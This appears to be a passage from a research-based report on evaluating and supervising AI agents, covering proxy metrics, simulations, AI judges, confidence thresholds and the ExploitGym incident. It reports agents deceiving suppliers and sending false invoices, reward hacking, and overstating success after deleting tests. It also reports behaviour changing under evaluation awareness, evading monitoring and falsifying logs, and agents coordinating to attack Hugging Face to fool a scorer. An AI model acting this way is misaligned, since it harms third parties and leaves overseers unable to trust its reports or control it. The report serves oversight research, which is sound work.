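An agent that maximises the score will send the alerts, which raise the score by 160 but reduce actual renewals by 100. Only 52% of active customers now renew instead of 80%, so the past relation between activity and renewal no longer holds. With 1,000 new customers a month, the company would send alerts to twelve monthly groups before the first renewals came due, losing 1,200 renewals.

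Both kinds of failure contribute to the loss. The alerts annoy people in a way that the index doesn't measure, and opening the app is no longer a sign that a customer likes it. The agent only has to try several actions and keep the one with the highest score, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

Trying many actions also makes lucky results more likely. If an agent tests 100 equally good headlines and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the headline with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 points better than it is, on average. Repeating the test on new customers would reveal this error, but not the problem with the alerts, because they really do make more people open the app.

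The company could add complaints and uninstalls to the index. It could also withhold the agent's changes from a random group of customers and compare them with the other customers at renewal. This comparison would protect future customers more than present ones. The company can reasonably rely on the index when the agent chooses among familiar actions, but it should ask for new evidence when the agent tries a different kind of action. Harm that the index doesn't measure is part of the blind share, which more frequent checks can't reduce.

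### Tests on past data

If a company has old cases with known outcomes, it can ask an agent what it would have done in each one. This can reveal thousands of errors in an afternoon, such as misread applications or bad forecasts. The cases should be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes. Even then, the records show only the results of decisions that people made, so they don't show whether applicants who were refused loans would have repaid them.

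Random variation in past decisions helps estimate how an agent's decisions would have turned out. Suppose a newspaper offered a discount to a random 20% of its 1,000 subscribers, and an agent would have offered it to 500 of them. About 100 of those 500 actually received it. If 60 of them stayed, counting each one five times gives an estimate of 300 who would have stayed if all 500 had received the discount. Of the 500 to whom the agent would not have offered the discount, about 400 did not receive it. If 280 of them stayed, counting each one 1.25 times gives an estimate of 350. The agent's policy would therefore have kept an estimated 650 of the 1,000 subscribers.

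This method can't evaluate an action that nobody took in the past, and the usable data shrinks quickly as an agent makes more decisions that depend on one another. If an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions in a row, and the company made each past decision by coin toss, only one record in 1,024 will match the agent's whole sequence. Past data can therefore be good evidence about single decisions but very weak evidence about long sequences, where a company most wants to know whether supervision is necessary.

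### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, an agent receives live cases and records what it would do, while a person makes the actual decisions. The company learns how the agent handles current, messy information and how often it disagrees with staff. The agent's mistakes don't affect customers, so the company can wait for slow outcomes.

The outcomes still take time to arrive, and some never do. If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the agent would have hired, no one finds out how well that applicant would have performed. Reviewers can examine these cases, but then the verdict depends on their judgement.

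A company also learns little about long plans from shadow runs. Suppose an agent shadowing a shop manager would order 50 crates of soft drinks, but the manager orders ten. The next morning the stockroom has ten crates, so the agent never has to deal with the other 40. Customers don't respond to the agent either, and nobody tries to talk it into a discount. A company needs a simulation to see how an agent copes with the consequences of its own decisions without risking real harm.

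### Simulated users

Many developers test customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They can run thousands of conversations overnight, and nobody is harmed if the agent cancels the wrong order. The results carry over to real customers only if the simulated customers behave like them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. τ-bench's automatic score, which records only success or failure, did not reflect differences in the quality of the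 conversation or in how fully the agent had solved the problem.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. So an agent might score 84% with one simulated customer and 75% with another, and the developers' choice between them would determine whether it met an 80% requirement.

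The simulations also made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. These errors can cancel out, so a simulation can be accurate on average but wrong about particular types of task. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company could therefore approve an agent based on its average score and discover only after launch that it serves some customers badly.

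Neither study suggests abandoning simulated users, which are useful for finding obvious faults and cheaply comparing many versions of an agent. But before a company lets an agent deal with customers unsupervised, it needs a sample of the agent's conversations with real people, including some who are confused or angry.

### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, has tested agents in simulated and real businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes its original simulation, in which agents ordered stock, set prices and paid daily fees for a vending machine. Each task was easy, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell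 into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up.

Later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money, that employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the model at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The simulation had correctly suggested that agents could go badly wrong over a long run, but the profits in the simulation were a poor guide to how an agent would do with real customers who enjoyed tricking it.

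Andon Labs used what it learned from its real vending machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. GPT-6 Astra ranks first, with an average final balance of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. The three models in that report also deceived suppliers, for example by keeping goods they had not paid for. A real supplier might stop deliveries or sue, but those consequences affect the final balance only if the simulation includes them.

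The office shop improved too. The Decoder reported that it began to make money in its second phase, after Anthropic upgraded the model and added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half, but Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which both cost the shop revenue. Using the number of discounts as a proxy for financial discipline would therefore have overstated the improvement. Anthropic also changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the new model.

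Larger real businesses have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders correctly considered unlikely. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was making losses, although its employees were satisfied. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a visit by the local news site SFGate, which found no customers.

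Some of Luna's mistakes resembled those in the simulation. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna forgot the lateness policy it had written, and needed a reminder before dismissing someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The original Vending-Bench agents had similarly forgotten their orders. But the simulation had no employees, so it couldn't show how such a lapse would affect them.

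The Vending-Bench 2 simulation also leaves out the hardest part of running many businesses, which is getting customers to come. Its sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week, so an agent that chooses reasonable products and prices will sell something, even though a real shop that did the same might still attract no customers.

The latest test with real businesses suggests that this difference matters a lot. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and the models received no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

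An Astra model led the simulated ranking, and GPT-6.2 Astra also led the real one, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It lost the least because it spent little on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it interpreted a delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people.

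The 77-hour profit is itself a proxy signal. A business pays for advertising first and may earn the money back over months, so a short test favours agents that spend nothing. Early sales can also make a business look better than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported favourably on a Stockholm café two weeks after an AI began running it for Andon Labs, but a new café run by an AI probably attracts curious visitors who won't come back. A test with real money and real customers avoids the errors of a simulation, but it still takes time to show the outcome.

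Real tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. When email providers blocked one of them, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it instead sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. A simulation could have revealed this behaviour safely, but only if its designers had thought to give the agent a way to bill strangers.

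### When the agent knows it is in a simulation

Even a realistic simulation can mislead if the agent recognises it and behaves differently. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was taking Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

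A few weeks later, the same model made nearly all the sales in Andon Labs' real test. Its suspicion may have made it look less capable in the simulation than it was, but the real businesses differed too much from the simulation to establish this. The suspicion was also partly justified, since the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers.

A model can also look safer than it is when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate only slightly for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

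An agent may behave differently in a simulation if it recognizes that it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a judge found that the model's internal awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. Without that information, a company can't correct simulated results for the effect of this awareness. It could instead compare how often the agent takes forbidden shortcuts in simulations and in similar supervised work with real customers, and rely on the simulation only for tasks where the two rates are close.

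## How far can an AI judge or the agent's own confidence be trusted?

A company that can't wait for real outcomes can ask an AI judge to grade an agent's work. The judge can do this within minutes, even for a hiring decision whose result will take a year to appear. The company can also ask the agent how likely its own work is to be right, which costs almost nothing. Both answers are proxies for the real outcome, so they justify letting the agent work unsupervised for longer only if they reveal the errors that matter.

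### What a judge sees and does

A judge is usually an ordinary language model whose prompt contains the task, evidence of what the agent did, and instructions for grading the agent's work. The evidence may be the agent's final answer, its record of actions, screenshots or the files it changed. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two attempts.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge that Microsoft Research built for agents that use websites. Suppose a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none. The judge first writes a list of criteria from the request alone, because a model that has already seen the agent's work tends to write criteria that fit that work. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and extracts evidence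 from the most relevant ones. If organic berries were in stock, it drops the criterion about ordinary ones. It scores the remaining criteria, giving the screenshots priority over the agent's own account, and checks separately for anything the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket.

The Universal Verifier gives an agent a score from zero to one for how well it carried out the task, and a separate yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that found the right berries but had no password for the shop's login page would get a high score and a no.

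A judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the evidence it is given. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because their text was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Naturally occurring faults are probably harder to spot than planted ones.

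The judge also needs the constraints on the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given the user's request without those constraints did nearly as much harm as one not given the task at all. A company could easily make this mistake by putting its policies in the agent's instructions and giving the judge only the customer's message.

Some AI judges only read an agent's work, while others can also run tests or query a database. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a small model that wrote programs and then judged them without running them. About 30% of the programs passed a set of hidden tests, but the judge accepted about 45% of those that failed. A judge that could run such tests would have rejected them. Tools help less with a shortlist of job applicants, because they can confirm a candidate's qualifications but not how well the candidate will do the job.

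Judges do much better when they are given the correct answers. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports that such a judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers. Only seven of the 50 were correct, however, so the test provides little evidence of how often the judge rejects correct answers. Companies have correct answers for old cases but rarely for new ones.

### How accurate are judges on long records?

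A judge's false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, and its false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Rosset and colleagues measured both rates for the Universal Verifier and two older judges. In-house experts labelled 140 runs by a small web agent called Fara-7B, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people per run.

| Judge and model | False passes, in-house labels | False fails, in-house labels | False passes, outside labels | False fails, outside labels |
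|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The 1% figure is probably too low, because the developers refined the Universal Verifier on the same 140 runs. The 8% figure, from outside labels, is a fairer estimate. With a newer model, the older judges gave fewer false passes but more false fails. Most of the Universal Verifier's advantage therefore seems to come from how it selects evidence.

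Judges had done badly on this kind of work a year earlier. According to Rosset and colleagues, Lù and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 expert-labelled runs for a benchmark called AgentRewardBench and found no judge with a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too, so matching a human reviewer on this kind of work is a modest achievement. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and one when they always agree. The Universal Verifier's kappa with the outside annotators was 0.58, while the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53 to 0.57. After reading the judge's reasoning, the annotators reversed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The judge had found mistakes they had missed,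 though some annotators may have just deferred to it. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports similar agreement on labelling errors in agents' records, with a kappa of 0.47 between two people and 0.54 between a judge and each of them.

A supervisor of a long run also needs to know, before it finishes, whether the agent is on course. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with more than 67,000 human labels on 305 computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. It scored the judges out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3 at recognising when the agent had completed a subgoal, close to a second person's 97.6. It scored only 74.7 at recognising whether a step made progress, against 94.1 for people, and 61.9 at recognising whether a subgoal was possible at all, against 91.6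 for people.

The judge was too optimistic. It called a subgoal impossible 5.1% of the time, while people did so 15.3% of the time, and giving it more time to reason made it more optimistic. An agent could therefore spend hours on something impossible without the judge flagging it. Newer models may do better, but accuracy on finished work overstates how useful a judge is partway through. The judge's advantage is that it cost only about 82 cents per task, while human annotators took between five and 20 hours.

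An AI judge that detects problems doesn't help if its verdict has no effect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food and drink ordering agent using program-generated test conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate flagged none. In an earlier batch, it had caught two of nine recurring problems.

The judge had flagged many of the faults. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of the order. It filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its grading form had no category for them. The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the judge couldn't reject anything and did nothing to shorten the agent's unsupervised interval.

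### From a false-pass rate to undetected errors

The number of errors a judge misses depends on the agent as well as the judge. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 1,000 tasks correctly, and the judge has the Universal Verifier's error rates on outside labels. The judge passes 8% of the 200 failures, or 16, and rejects 31% of the 800 successes, or 248. The table shows the same calculation for a worse agent and a better one.

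| Agent's success rate | Failures | Undetected failures | Good work rejected | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 40 | 155 | 10.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 248 | 2.8% |
| 98% | 20 | About 2 | 304 | 0.2% |

If each undetected failure does $20 of harm a day and the real outcome takes ninety days to appear, the 16 failures in the middle row do $28,800 of harm. With the original WebJudge's 40% false-pass rate, there would be 80 undetected failures and $144,000 of harm. Running the same judge more often would not lower either figure much, because it would mostly miss the same failures each time.

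With the best agent, false fails become the bigger problem. People would have to review about 322 rejected tasks to find 18 real failures.

If a company knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of tasks that the judge rejects:

failure rate = (share rejected − false-fail rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

In the middle row, the judge rejects 432 of 1,000 tasks, so the formula gives (0.432 − 0.31) ÷ 0.61, or 20%, which is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula fails for a gate like theirs. If a gate never rejects anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the lack of rejections gives no information about the number of defects.

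The formula also fails if the judge's error rates come from a different agent. Suppose the company switches to an agent that succeeds just as often but whose mistakes look more plausible, so the judge passes 30% of them. The judge then rejects 388 tasks, and if the company still uses the old rates, it will estimate a failure rate of 12.8% instead of 20%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that error rates can't in general carry over from one agent to another, because they depend on the records the judge reads. It recommends having people audit a random sample of each agent's work.

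The sample must include work that the judge accepted, because only accepted work can contain false passes. If people audit 100 randomly chosen accepted tasks and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of accepted tasks contain errors that people can see.

### Why more judges may not help

A judge is most likely to miss an error it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had reached the same wrong answer. Using one model as both agent and judge therefore seems risky, and an obvious remedy is a panel of judges from different companies.

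Panels help less than their size suggests. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n judges carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, ten judges are worth fewer than four. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent votes and didn't meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that they were wrong in the same places.

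Most of this evidence comes from short texts. On a record of several hundred steps, judges might miss different things, so a panel could be more useful. But a second source of evidence, such as the shop's database, will usually add more than another model reading the same record.

### Training and searching against a judge

An AI judge's errors become more serious when an agent learns from the judge's verdicts. Zhou trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it when it judged its own answers to be correct. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Its wrong answers also became more convincing to models from other families. A panel of three models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

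Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its written reasoning. When the model could reason normally, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy after training was about nine percentage points instead of 74. This gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate agent has less room to exploit its judge.

The best remedy was to have the judge solve each problem without seeing the agent's answer, then compare the two answers. This cut the false-pass rate from 72% to 1.2%, and the rate stayed at zero when Zhou used the new verdicts for training. Telling the judge to rework the problem had not helped, because seeing the agent's answer influenced its calculations. An independent judge passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This guarantee is strong for school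 mathematics but weak for hiring, where the judge's own choice may be no better than the agent's.

Training can also turn a judge's slight doubt into a model's consistent refusal to answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known, though it still named those of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer 94% of the time, which shows that it had not forgotten them.

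A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt. Neither overall accuracy nor refusal rates revealed it. But when a lenient judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised that answer and its performance on new questions hardly changed. Auditors should therefore look for types of task on which a judge is unusually strict or lenient, as well as checking its average.

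Searching for outputs that a judge rates highly can cause similar problems, even without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found which keywords improved a judge's ratings and began every explanation with a preamble full of them. The judge's developers had tuned it to agree with people on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed with people on only 51.9% of the full set. The paper recommends letting mechanical checks overrule the judge.

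Using an AI judge to choose among a few attempts can still be useful. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge compared several attempts at each task and submitted the one it rated best. This raised the benchmarks' own scores on all four tested, which covered coding, robotics and medicine. Choosing among a few attempts gives an agent less opportunity to exploit the judge than a long training run does. But Zhou found that selection alone inflated verdicts in code and competition mathematics, so a company that selects work this way should keep a separate measure of quality that is never used in the selection.

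### Rewarding steps before their results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that doesn't use later results at all. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method comes from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval

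The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer considers each step sensible when the agent takes it. The agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that succeeds several steps later.

In the first experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led the model to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones, even though the overseer gave the same feedback as in ordinary training.

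In the second experiment, a model summarised each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

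In the third experiment, a simple program had to push a box into a hole under a camera that ended the game once it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the program to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. Training with MONA did not teach it to do this, even when the researchers added some noise to the overseer's estimates.

The tasks were small and artificial, and two were only two steps long, but they offer a way to train agents for work whose outcomes arrive late, because the overseer can approve each step immediately. Waiting for the outcome may even be harmful. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on how a fixed copy of the model would decide from the summary, the trained model again hid nationality in the summary's tone.

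An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. An example is the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first.

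They advise developers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Companies applying the same principle to agents already in use would let an agent work unsupervised until it had done as much as a reviewer can judge at once, whether that took minutes or days.

### When confidence buys autonomy

An agent's own confidence can be informative. Yue and Vance asked an untrained model each question 32 times and withheld its answer where the attempts disagreed most. This method chose which questions to answer about as well as a model trained with the answer key. But checking for disagreement can't reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently. When at least 20 of the 32 attempts gave the same wrong answer, the method withheld that answer in at most 26% of cases.

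A company might let an agent act alone whenever its stated confidence exceeds some threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this creates an incentive to overstate it. In their model, the agent knows its true chance of success, p, and reports a confidence, r. It loses points for inaccurate reports and gains them for acting alone:

payoff = a × (1 if r reaches the threshold, otherwise 0) − c × (r − p)²

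Here a is the value of acting alone and c is the weight on accuracy. Without the first term, the agent does best by reporting r = p. With it, an agent whose true chance is below the threshold gains by overstating whenever

a > c × (threshold − p)²

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success, the threshold is 90% and c is one. The penalty for reporting 90% is 0.3², or 0.09, so the agent gains by overstating its confidence whenever acting alone is worth more than 0.09.

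The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and act without approval. It can achieve any two of these by reporting honestly and asking permission for difficult tasks, by overstating its confidence and acting without approval, or by replacing difficult tasks with easier ones that it can honestly expect to complete.

The proof assumes that some tasks are too hard for the agent to clear the threshold honestly, that the supervisor can't see the agent's true chance of success, and that the supervisor wants an accurate report on each task. If reports only need to be accurate on average, the trilemma no longer holds. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% is accurate on average, but the supervisor can't tell from its reports which tasks will fail.

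A supervisor who knows the agent's incentive to overstate its chance of success can sometimes compensate for it. If a, the value of acting alone, is 0.04 and c is 1, the agent will overstate its chance by up to 0.2. A supervisor who wants to approve only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success can therefore set the threshold at 90%. Agents with a true chance between 70% and 90% will report 90%, so the supervisor will approve the right tasks even though some reports are false. But if a is more than 0.09, even a threshold of 100% will let through some tasks with less than a 70% chance of success.

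Supervisors can also compare reports with results, but this takes many results. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 are enough to detect an overstatement of ten percentage points with at most a 5% chance of error either way, and about 2,400 to detect one of five points. The check is therefore slowest when results take months, which is also when a company most wants to rely on the agent's confidence.

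Lovén and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, using 540 combinations of settings. They sampled up to 32 answers per task from a small open model and selected the one with the highest payoff. Selection roughly halved the error in the confidence scores when there was no bonus for clearing the threshold, but the error was 41% higher with a large bonus than with no bonus. When the threshold was 70% and the model's real accuracy on a task was below it, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence just above the threshold, compared with 19% without selection. Two other open models showed the same pattern.

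This is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how deployed agents behave. The selection rule explicitly rewarded clearing the threshold and had access to the correct answers, and no model learned to overstate anything. The researchers took the confidence scores from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because they had abandoned an earlier version in which the model stated its confidence.

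Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to get honest confidence reports, both of which give up some autonomy. The first enforces the agent's honesty from outside and passes difficult tasks to a competent person or a better model. The second has a separate critic report the confidence, trained only for accuracy and with nothing to gain from the agent's autonomy. The critic must know as much about the task as the agent does, and small errors in its estimates still let through some tasks that a person should have seen.

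## Does a good result show that the agent acted acceptably?

A check on an agent's result covers only what the company asked for. An agent can pass it after deleting another team's files, ignoring an instruction or tampering with the check itself, and a faster check would not reveal this. The arguments so far would support leaving agents alone for a long time if a check recognised every bad result within seconds, but they don't account for these actions.

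### What a pass can hide

In one real coding session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had updated them all. The code compiled and passed an automatic style check, so a quick look at the result would have found nothing wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe overstatement of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. Some agents merged changes into the main version of the code without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

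Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much this can distort a simple pass rate by giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A program that checked only the answers would therefore accept cheating in 15.4% of attempts, however quickly it checked them.

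Adding a list of forbidden behaviours to the prompt, with a warning that cheating meant failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the rate rose for four models. Estimates vary a lot between audits. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from one hacking benchmark, though NIST warns that its review tool may have missed cases.

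Users complain more about side effects than about cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which an AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and they include only misbehaviour that someone noticed. If an agent deletes a file that nobody needs for a year, the collection won't include the deletion until then.

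The objection has less force for some work. A machine-checked proof is valid no matter how an agent found it. But the proof checker doesn't check what the agent did to other people's computers while looking for the proof.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string from a piece of software by exploiting one particular weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

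Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of those 700 ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

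The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. However, they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject a string obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

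OpenAI had not turned on any such check. An agent that submitted the string would have passed, even though it had broken the test's central rule. The score also did not cover anything the agents did to another company.

The agents mistakenly believed that someone was checking their conduct. This did not deter them, and it gave them a reason to falsify the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified records of actions. All the cases they found were small trials and easy to spot, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

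The table lists the agents' actions alongside people's responses. The dates up to July 13 come from Wijk and colleagues, and the last two come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Gained control of a shared internal system, where agents were already leaving one another messages | |
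| July 4–6 | Used the system so heavily that it failed | OpenAI investigated, then replaced the system |
| July 7 | Began new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI approved the restart |
| July 8 | Set up new message boards | |
| July 11 | Attacked Hugging Face in their hundreds | |
| July 12 | Stopped running in large numbers, for unknown reasons | |
| July 13 | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
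| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 21 | | OpenAI confirmed its involvement |

The main board was active for four to five days before Hugging Face shut the agents out, and the attack lasted two to three days. OpenAI has said that agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and an outage in July prompted the security investigation. After OpenAI replaced the system and restarted the tests, agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

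OpenAI also learned of its own role late. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company discovered that it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the agents had tried to warn a person.

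Observers could have read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, where the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But a transcript shortens the time an agent runs unsupervised only if someone reads it while the run can still be stopped.

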